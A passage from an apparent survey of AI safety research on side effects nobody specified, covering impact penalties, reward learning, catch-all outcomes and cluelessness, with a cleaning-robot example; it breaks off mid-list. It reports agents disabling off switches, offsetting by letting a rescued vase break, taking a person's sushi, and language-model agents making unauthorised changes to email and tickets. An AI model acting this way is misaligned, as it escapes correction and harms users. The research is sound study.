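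In another experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. One version of the robot learned from every push, and the other discounted pushes it couldn't explain. The discounting version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the relevant feature was missing, and did no worse when the feature was present. People noticed fewer unwanted changes with it, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. Discounting a correction keeps a robot from learning something false, but doesn't teach it what the person meant. If an overseer pushes the cleaning robot's arm away from the solvent, the robot should stop and ask, as Bobu and colleagues suggest for tasks that people and robots share.

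### Teaching a new feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot requests *feature traces* when its confidence falls below a threshold. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop outwards. A small neural network learns the feature from comparisons between every pair of points along the path, so a trace with 31 points provides 465 comparisons.

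An expert needed about four traces to teach a simple feature, such as distance from the laptop, and many more to teach a more complicated one. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones.

To teach the cleaning robot about vapour, someone could carry the robot from an open bottle of solvent to a window. This would work only if the robot could sense vapour. The arm in these experiments received the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and it could not have learned about air quality from those, however many traces it was given. The person would also have to know about the vapour.

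*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a milder problem, where the robot's list of features includes a relevant one but people neglect it while demonstrating. Neglected features vary much more between demonstrations than features people attend to. Wide variation could also mean that people don't care about the feature, so the robot names it and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

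In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's own attempt first lowered it by 0.016. These effects are small, and the robot in the study always named the right feature. The method also needs a list of candidate features. In one simulation, GPT-5.2 removed irrelevant features from the list, but the researchers didn't ask it to add any. A language model asked to add features might well suggest solvent fumes, since they are a familiar hazard.

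### When the model of choice is wrong

A robot with a complete list of features can still infer the wrong goals if it misunderstands how people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard reward learning tends to infer that the person enjoys vegetables.

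The main example has three situations, which could describe a cleaning robot. Most of the time the robot waits, with a reward of 0, and at each step there is a one in a hundred chance that a room needs cleaning. It then fetches a fan, for a reward of −1, and finishes the room, for a reward of 100. A full cycle takes about 102 steps, so the robot averages 0.97 per step. Suppose the robot has seen people fetch fans and wrongly concludes that holding one has a reward of 5. By this reward, it would get 5 per step by holding the fan forever and only about 1 by cleaning. It therefore never cleans anything, and its real reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

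Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight confusion of means with ends produces the worst result, provided the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the standard method learns only how promising each situation is, not how good it is in itself. Although the proof of severe harm covers only this example, they expect the same problem wherever people can rarely reach the goal but can easily remain at a step on the way to it.

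### Longer lists and open lists

Another approach is to consider far more goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of this kind. A simulated player completed 80% of an unfamiliar house in 158 actions with the assistant's help, and 71% in 200 actions alone. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

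But those goals are all arrangements of ten kinds of block on a small grid. They don't include a player's wish for the assistant to keep out of the way or to build quietly. The number of goals is therefore little evidence of whether the list covers what people care about.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) does not use a fixed list of features. Its example is a grocery assistant that infers goals from conversation, without knowing in advance which items a shop might stock or what the customer might want. A cleaning robot built this way could add keeping the air next door clean to its goals as soon as a neighbour mentioned it, without a designer having to supply a new feature.

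## Penalties for side effects nobody named, from 2017

Robots that learn goals from people need some evidence about each thing people care about. Impact penalties are meant to work without such evidence, by lowering the robot's score when it changes the world or what remains possible in it. Most harms involve some change, so the robot should have a reason to avoid them even if the designer has never thought of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot can safely pursue a suitable proxy if it holds fixed every attribute the proxy leaves out, which gives the idea some support.

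### Comparing billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is the value of its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. They measure impact against a world in which the AI never came on, because its start signal failed to get through.

The comparison between the two worlds would use millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all these quantities are grouped together and treated as the same. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any group.

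Nobody has to say which values of these quantities are good. An AI that seized control of the world would disturb a great many of them, whatever its goal. Comparing probabilities also excludes most unpredictable consequences from the measured impact. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote then swings an election, the AI's impact still counts as low, because nobody could have predicted the result.

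The formula seems poorly suited to so many quantities, though. Thirty coin tosses divide the possible worlds into about a billion groups, each with a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that fixed one of the coins would change no group's probability by more than that. Adding up the differences over all the groups would avoid this problem. Small local harms are harder to detect, since a headache in one flat has no noticeable effect on the Shanghai stock exchange.

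### Two ways to measure lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into two design choices, a state to compare the world with and a way of measuring the difference. The agent's total reward is

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state and s′ is the *baseline*, the state used for comparison. The *deviation measure* d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β scales the penalty against the task reward. With a suitable weight, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but will walk around a vase if breaking it would save only a moment.

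Their deviation measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x in the model. In the simplest version, for a predictable world, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can ever get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, reach(s, x) is lower for states that take longer to reach.

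Suppose the cleaning robot's model records only whether the room is clean or dirty. The room can always be cleaned or get dirty again, so neither cleaner makes any state unreachable. The penalty is therefore zero and solvent scores higher, 9 to 6, with nothing to indicate that the model leaves out the air.

If the model also records the air next door as clean or fouled, it has four states. Suppose solvent fouls the air permanently. The robot can then no longer reach the two states with clean air, so d is 0.5. With a weight of 10, solvent scores 9 − 5 = 4, which is less than water scores. The robot needed a variable for air, but nobody had to tell it that foul air is bad.

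The result depends on how the model describes the fouling:

| What the robot's model contains | Average share of states lost | Solvent's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room only | 0 | 9 | Solvent |
| Room and air, with permanent fouling every time | 0.5 | 4 | Water |
| Room and air, with permanent fouling one time in five | 0.1 | 8 | Solvent |
| Room and air, with fouling that clears overnight | 0 | 9 | Solvent |

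In the third row, the robot would choose water only if the weight exceeded 30. In the fourth, the vapour might make a neighbour seriously ill before it cleared, but the model has no variable for the neighbour. The penalty measures lost possibilities, which may be only loosely related to how much anybody suffers.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which needn't include the right one. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could achieve on goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is then

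R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅),

where R(a) is the task reward and λ is the weight. This method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects shutdown could achieve far more on almost any goal by disabling its off switch, so disabling it is expensive.

### Why random goals can work

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, by giving each state a random value between 0 and 1. Two of the four states in the robot's model have clean air, so each goal has an even chance of giving its highest value to one of them. If it does, permanently fouling the air would reduce how well the robot could achieve that goal. With five random goals, the chance that fouling affects none of them is 1 in 32. But if the model has no variable for air, no goal defined on its states can depend on the air, however many goals the designer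 generates.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five *gridworlds*, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own useful work, and interfering with a process already under way. An agent with no penalty behaved well in two of the five. A planning agent with the full method and a perfect model behaved well in all five, and a version that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test. Both used the same penalty weight, 0.67, in every test. Five random goals were enough for good results.

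Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that how well an agent can achieve one goal is closely linked to how well it can achieve others. The link is easy to explain in these worlds because each has few states and one possible side effect, which the states record.

### What to compare the world with

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a person is about to eat a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. Agents that used relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt.

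Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This can lead to *offsetting*. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to fall and break, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

Turner and colleagues' *stepwise inaction* baseline asks what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it and compared all three baselines, averaging over 20 runs. With discounted relative reachability, the results were:

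| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box that can get stuck in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Never having acted | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline. It gave every irreversible move the maximum penalty, so the agent had no reason to prefer a small irreversible change to a large one. The experimenters chose each penalty's weight from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a score that already included the side effect. The results show that a good weight exists, but a designer who didn't know about the side effect couldn't use such a score to find it.

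### Delayed effects

Comparing one step with doing nothing can miss harms that take time to appear. Suppose the cleaning robot leaves a bottle of solvent open. It could still close the bottle a step later, so its abilities have hardly changed, and the penalty is close to zero. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With their usual discounting, staying on forever is worth 250. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1 before scaling, because the agent could have waited and disabled it at the next step.

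The remedy is to predict what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing. Leaving the bottle open now carries a penalty for all the vapour that would escape. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this removes the agent's incentive to offset even when offsetting is desirable. In an example taken from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it.

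The robot has the same problem with the bottle. It incurs a penalty for the vapour when it opens the bottle, and closing the bottle doesn't reduce that penalty. If the penalty also counts gains in ability, the robot may incur another one for closing the bottle, because this leads to a different outcome than doing nothing would.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. It leaves open which future tasks to include. A separate proposal from the same work allows offsetting but rewards the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that this gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion.

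Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car's driving system does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the system would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder set of tests and concluded that these penalties needed more work before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the score, but the agent can easily destroy them by passing nearby. The side-effect measure compares the final green cells with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

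*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording images of the game. A neural network then learned to compress each image into one number from which it could roughly reconstruct the image. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on the real task with the penalty.

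| Task | Side effects compared with the same learner without a penalty | Reward compared with the same learner |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A simple penalty for any change to the starting cells protected the green cells better in two of the three tasks without random new cells. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and usually earned none in tasks where new cells appeared.

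The researchers generally tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. In a further test with a new level every episode, even the method's worst settings led to fewer side effects than no penalty. The reduction is clear, but the reason for it is less clear. The researchers had expected more auxiliary goals to help, as in the gridworlds, but four or eight goals did worse than one. They also suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its main task.

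### Can a learned representation replace the list?

In SafeLife, nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, so the compressed image replaced a written list of things to protect. But the green cells were visible in the images, whereas the cleaning robot may have no air sensor.

Even with a sensor, the network might discard the reading. It learns to reproduce whole images, so it may keep whatever accounts for most of the variation and lose a faint trace of vapour. The choice of compression also matters. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random weighted sum of the pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random new cells but only slightly in the others. They add that an agent's auxiliary goals may not reflect its effects on distant places, and that they hadn't tested worlds the agent can only partly observe. Both limits apply to the flat next door,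 which is distant and mostly unobserved.

Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested using tasks the agent has already learned as auxiliary goals. A robot that had once learned to keep rooms well ventilated would then avoid polluting the air, even if nobody had mentioned solvent. Designers would have to list training tasks instead of harms, which might be easier, since one task can cover many harms.

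### Counting everything and still doing the work

A more detailed model should catch more harms, but it also counts more effects from harmless actions. Suppose the robot's model gains a variable for the floor's old polish, which water permanently wears away. Water now puts half the states out of reach, just as solvent does by fouling the air. Both cleaners carry the same penalty, so solvent scores higher than water at every penalty weight. The robot uses solvent if the weight is below 18 and does nothing if it is above 18.

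Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might start with a very high penalty weight and lower it until the AI does something useful, but the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Turner and colleagues are more hopeful about lowering the weight gradually, which seemed to work in their gridworlds.

Better prediction can make the problem worse, because many real environments are chaotic. Almost any action eventually changes the weather, so an agent that can predict such changes will find that everything it does has a large impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth's orbit. If impact is measured by the mass eventually displaced, killing everyone would count as trivial by comparison, so the measure has to include some judgement about what matters.

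Lindner and colleagues make the same point with the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty only changes how much the plant produces.

The measure may also change as the robot learns. If the model divides "fouled" into nine grades, and solvent permanently rules out only the states with perfectly clean air, the share of states lost falls from a half to a tenth. With a weight of 10, solvent again scores higher, 8 to 6. Naiff and Goel found almost no research on what happens to impact measures when an agent's model changes, although they consider this question as important as the choice of baseline. They also describe Armstrong's result that an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building another agent, since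 the penalty covers only what the first agent can do.

### Why impact might still be easier than values

Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact. Where people disagree, the designer can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is, because overestimating impact only makes the AI somewhat less useful.

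They also argue that the variables needn't be ones people care about. If the moon disappeared, the knock-on effects would be enormous, so a variable for the moon is useful even to someone indifferent to it. This is probably the best answer to the problem of missing variables. For example, a robot with no variable for air might still have one for visits to the building's doctor, which solvent vapour could increase. But the argument is much stronger for catastrophes, which affect nearly everything, than for solvent vapour.

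Turner and colleagues defend a more modest aim. They expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later, so the penalty only has to prevent irreversible damage in the meantime. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim a complete solution either. They describe avoiding the bad behaviour in their tests as the minimum for a safe and useful agent.

### Asking which features may change

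Armstrong and Levinstein observe that designers can describe the effects they want much more easily than the ones they don't. For example, the designer of the cleaning robot could exempt the floor's polish from the penalty. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that the agent ask about such exemptions. According to Lindner and colleagues, the agent asks a human overseer the most informative questions to learn which features of its environment it may change.

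The cleaning robot would ask whether it may wear away the polish, and the overseer would probably agree. The robot would also ask whether it may foul the air next door. The overseer could refuse even without ever having thought of solvent vapour, because recognising a harm is easier than foreseeing it. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt a question instead of ruling out the action.

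The robot can ask only about features in its model, and Krakovna and colleagues consider the approach too dependent on those features to be general. The overseer also has to understand the question, and could easily approve one like "May I raise sensor 14 to 0.3?" without understanding it.

Another method, from Shah and colleagues in 2019, infers what people want from how they have already arranged things. If a room is full of intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them. Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to interfere with other people's actions, because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

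### Penalties and permissions for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each possible action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe default. After each step, the weight changes by the rule

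new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. Harm therefore makes the agent more cautious, and safe steps gradually relax it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

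The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With α at 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. With α at 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, about the same as without a penalty.

The proof assumes that every action other than the default changes at least one overseer's score. If no score reflects the vapour or anything else about using solvent, the penalty for solvent is zero, however large λ is. The controller also has to observe the loss. If nobody connects the neighbours' headaches with the robot, every day counts as safe and λ keeps falling. Once someone reports a loss, λ rises without anyone having to identify the cause, and solvent becomes less attractive if any overseer scores it differently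 from the default. In the game, each of the five overseers had a concern, such as honesty or fairness, that the designers had named in advance. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user has not authorised as a side effect, apart from routine bookkeeping. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with an explicit list of authorised changes. For example, if the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, also commenting on the linked internal ticket counts as a side effect.

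Eleven language models attempted every task, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still had a side effect.

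A list of permitted changes forbids everything not on it, including changes nobody foresaw. This works in office software, where every change is a recorded operation on a known object. The benchmark checks only those operations, so it can flag an email sent to the wrong person but can't measure what happens after that person reads it.

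## Allowing in advance for outcomes one cannot describe, from 2017

A cleaning robot, unlike office software, can have effects that nobody thought to list, and its designer may well suspect this. An agent that treats its list of outcomes as incomplete could reserve some probability for the missing ones and give them a value, even without knowing what they are.

### A consequence called "none of the above"

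In Karni and Vierø's theory of reverse Bayesianism, the agent acts as though its current list were complete, even if discoveries have already proved it wrong several times. Their second theory, in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), drops this assumption. It adds a *catch-all*, written x, to the list of consequences. The catch-all means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

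As before, a state assigns one consequence to every action. A robot with two cleaners that knows only the consequences "clean" and "dirty" now has 3² = 9 states:

| | Solvent: clean | Solvent: dirty | Solvent: x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Water: clean** | described | described | something new |
| **Water: dirty** | described | described | something new |
| **Water: x** | something new | something new | something new |

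Karni and Vierø infer an agent's beliefs and values from its choices among bets, so somebody must be able to settle every bet. A bet can pay "clean" or "dirty" in any state, but it can pay x only in the five states where at least one cleaner produces something new, because the person offering the bet can then deliver the new consequence, whatever it turns out to be. In the other four states there is nothing new to deliver, so a promise to pay x would be meaningless.

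So nobody can offer x for certain, though standard theories would require this. Karni and Vierø therefore add an axiom that the agent's ranking of x against the known consequences, in the states where x can be paid, must not depend on what the bet pays in the other states. They then prove that the agent's choices reveal a probability for every state and a utility for x and every known consequence.

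Suppose "clean" is worth 10 and "dirty" is worth 0. If the robot is indifferent between a 95% chance of "clean" and a bet that yields "clean" unless something new appears, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to something new appearing. Suppose too that, in the states with something new, it is indifferent between "dirty" and a gamble with a one in six chance of x and "clean" otherwise. Then x is worth −50, because 5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 50 = 0.

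### How the catch-all changes the robot's choice

Suppose the robot gives x a probability of 0.05 if it uses solvent and 0.001 if it uses water, which people have used on floors for centuries. If nothing new happens, solvent is worth 9 and water is worth 6, as in the designer's table. The expected values are therefore 0.95 × 9 + 0.05x for solvent and 0.999 × 6 + 0.001x for water.

| Utility of x | Solvent | Water | Choice |
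|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.55 | 5.99 | Solvent |
| −50 | 6.05 | 5.94 | Solvent |
| −100 | 3.55 | 5.89 | Water |
| −300 | −6.45 | 5.69 | Water |

The robot's choice flips when x is worth about −52. If the chance of a surprise with solvent were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the choice would flip at −324, so it depends heavily on the value and probability of an outcome the robot can't describe.

With x at −100, the robot would bet that solvent cleans better than water but would still use water. Karni and Vierø suggest looking for this pattern to find out whether people allow for the unknown. In their example, a patient chooses between an established medicine and a new one that did better in trials. A patient who would bet on the new medicine's success but takes the old one must be considering results that the bets didn't cover.

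### After a discovery

If the robot discovers that solvent can harm the neighbours, this consequence joins the list, and x now means "none of these three". There are now 16 states, and the robot can fully describe nine of them. As in reverse Bayesianism, the odds among the four states it could already describe stay the same. The odds among the five it couldn't describe also stay the same, if the probability of each is now the total for the states it splits into.

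A discovery can raise or lower the total probability of x. Karni and Vierø point out that each discovery of an unknown part of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discoveries of atoms and the structure of DNA suggested that people knew less than they had thought. An observer can measure the change by asking the agent to bet, before and after the discovery, on something new appearing.

The theory doesn't determine how the robot should react. The designer may have missed only the vapour, or may never have thought about indoor air, in which case the floor polish could be dangerous too.

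### What could justify the figure?

A person's choices can show that they value x at −50, but not whether they should. A robot has no attitude toward the unknown until its designer gives it one, so the designer needs some reason for the value they choose.

A single number may also be too crude. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, observes that people may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from it in warfare. Vierø also imagines someone choosing between two COVID-19 vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. This person prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second, because they expect a pleasant surprise from the first and a nasty one from the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the person is irrational.

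Vierø's theory therefore allows the utility of the unknown to vary with the action and the state. An observer can tell that a person distinguishes between unknowns if the person prefers one of two actions that look identical to the observer. But the observer can't tell how many kinds of unknown the person has in mind, because a surprise of middling value is equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst surprises.

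This would let the robot's designer assign a low value to surprises from solvent, which evaporates, and a higher one to surprises from water. But the designer would have to supply up to six figures instead of one, since each cleaner produces x in three states. More choices are consistent under this theory, but none of the figures are easier to justify.

Past surprises could provide some evidence about outcomes one cannot describe. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody can list all its side effects, but a policy-maker might expect the unlisted ones to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have been bad in the past. Steele and Stefánsson think this is much like ordinary reasoning, as when someone deciding whether to cycle to work allows for "some unusual road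 incident" without imagining a specific one, such as a flock of swooping magpies.

The robot's designer could do the same. Suppose that 10 of the last 200 new cleaning products had an effect that nobody expected, with an average utility of −80. If the designer gives x that utility and a probability of 0.05, solvent is worth 4.55 and water 5.91, so the robot uses water. But if the designer counts only products already approved for indoor use, and 2 in 100 of those had an unexpected effect, solvent is worth 7.22 and the robot uses it. The result depends on which past cases the designer considers similar, and the records leave out any harm that nobody traced to its cause.

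Steele and Stefánsson also present arguments for a consistency requirement, that an agent who expects a discovery should already hold the beliefs it expects, on average, to hold afterwards. If the robot expects that a surprise will make it think surprises are more likely, it should raise its estimate now. The requirement can be used to check whether an estimate conflicts with the agent's other beliefs, but not to produce the estimate.

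### Rules that avoid the figure

In 2015 the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed a model that needs no probability for surprises. As Karni and Vierø describe it, the model includes one unforeseen consequence that is better than all the known ones and another that is worse than all of them. The agent prefers actions that could bring a good surprise to actions that could bring none, and prefers those to actions that could bring a bad one. It uses known consequences only to compare actions within the same group.

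If the designer classes solvent as open to bad surprises and water as open to none, the robot uses water, however much better solvent cleans. But water could cause a bad surprise too. If the designer puts both cleaners in the same group, the robot goes back to comparing their known consequences, which favour solvent. The rule spares the designer a hard question about numbers, but deciding which options count as open to surprises is also hard. The rule also makes the robot reckless about anything classed as open to good surprises.

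An agent can sometimes ignore outcomes missing from its list. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone choosing a pension, who needn't consider a meteorite that would wipe out humanity because it would affect every pension equally. They advise allowing for unknown possibilities when a situation is new, very complex, or similar to one that has caused surprises before. By this standard, the robot's table is probably good enough for choosing between two mops, but not for choosing a new solvent.

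### An agent that doubts its causal models

*Unintended Consequences* adds a similar allowance to an agent that learns about causes and effects. The agent has several causal models and gives each a probability. It also has an estimate ξ(a) of the chance that action a will produce something none of the models can explain, and a value v* for such a surprise. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the action's expected value if the surprise doesn't happen).

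After each observation, the agent updates its estimates of where surprises are likely.

The paper's main example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras, not realising that people will breed cobras to collect it. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty actually results in −5. In the basic model, the governor is certain of being right and introduces the bounty. In a single round, a governor who assigned surprises a utility of −5 would not introduce the bounty if it had more than a 25% chance of causing one.

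The value v* also includes what the agent might gain later from a better understanding of the world. A robot with a high v* might try solvent because of what it could learn, especially if its other options are poor. For a robot near people, the designer would probably want to separate the value of learning from the harm done while learning, which a single v* doesn't allow. The model also doesn't specify how the agent should choose v* or update ξ.

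### Choices that may have no ranking

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that for some choices no figure is defensible. The argument concerns *impartial altruism*, which gives weight to everyone affected by an action, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out as three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, one needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
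2. If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no reason to expect this self to rank A above B, below B or level with it.
3. Because of unawareness, people's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. This differs from a tie, which a slight improvement to either option would break. If the designer could defend any utility for x between −300 and 100, solvent's advantage over water could be anywhere between −12.1 and 7.5. Making solvent slightly better would shift that range slightly but leave the ranking open.

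DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty and compassion, for instance, can still guide people. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary local goals, where people understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded.

DiGiovanni collects the main objections and answers them:

| Objection | DiGiovanni's reply |
|---|---|
| Unawareness is only a lack of information, like ordinary uncertainty (Greaves and MacAskill) | Under ordinary uncertainty, one can at least specify the outcomes one is weighing |
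| Unknown good and bad effects cancel out on average (MacAskill, Soares) | Discovering a new possibility changes what one should expect of the rest, and nothing keeps the two sides equal |
| Intuitions are at least slightly better than chance (Lewis) | They may follow biases instead of the truth, and it is unclear how to weigh them against other evidence |
| Some actions are obviously better, so a premise must be false (Chappell, Mogensen) | Nobody can directly perceive the sum of such complex consequences |
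| People face the same difficulty in everyday decisions and aren't helpless there (Ngo) | They are helpless only when the ranking depends on arbitrary choices about missing details |

*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends relying on simple arguments. It starts from the point that impartial consequentialists have to deal with other sources of imprecision anyway, such as the choice of initial probabilities, and treats unawareness similarly.

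In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a contest for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the three judges gave smaller prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

Ngo's objection matters most for the cleaning robot, because its choice between solvent and water also depends on a debatable figure. DiGiovanni's reply seems to work only if something, such as records of earlier cleaning products, narrows the range of defensible figures in local cases. A robot whose goals cover one building can use such records, but an AI system meant to improve the whole future has no comparable records.

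### Committing before awareness grows

An agent that expects its list to grow also has a reason not to fix its plans too early. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or carry on. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who can predict her policy perfectly and will swerve if she is committed to carrying on. She therefore seems to lose nothing by committing, whereas she would lose 1 if she swerved while the opponent carried on.

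But some opponents may be reckless and keep going whatever Alice does, and she loses 10 in a crash. If the probability of a reckless opponent is above 0.1, she should be prepared to swerve. If she commits before this possibility occurs to her, she sees no risk.

Alice could instead reconsider whenever she becomes aware of something new, using the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with. An ordinary opponent could exploit this by driving on, which would make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that no policy can always avoid both problems, and on balance prefers reconsidering. It worries that early, very capable AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do.

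### What a designer would gain

With x at −300, the catch-all reduces solvent's score by 0.05 × 309, or about 15. The designer could get the same choice by subtracting 15 from solvent's score directly, but the catch-all separates the chance of a surprise from how bad it would be, so a reviewer can question either. It also lets the robot try something new if the known benefit is large enough, whereas a quantilizer never takes an action outside its base distribution.

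The catch-all works only if the designer describes the known outcomes narrowly. If "clean" applies whether or not the neighbours are ill, the robot will never record illness from the vapour as a surprise. If the entry is instead "clean, with no complaints and no other unusual change", a complaint fits nothing on the list, which gives the robot a sign that the list is missing an outcome.

A catch-all could also give the robot the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires. If the robot gives x a probability of 0.05 and a utility of −40, solvent still has a higher expected utility than water, 6.55 compared with 5.95. But first asking an overseer who is right 95% of the time has an expected utility of about 8.0, so the robot asks. An overseer who has never heard of the vapour may still say yes, but a question about an unfamiliar solvent at least gives them a reason to read the label before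 answering.

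## Planning for the worst across many models of the world, from 2020

A catch-all puts every unknown outcome under one entry. An agent can also keep many models of how the world works and choose the action whose worst case across those models is best. Its designer then doesn't have to know which model is right.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a learning agent of this kind. At each step, the agent does the following:

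1. It gives every model in its set a probability, using Bayes' rule and everything it has observed.
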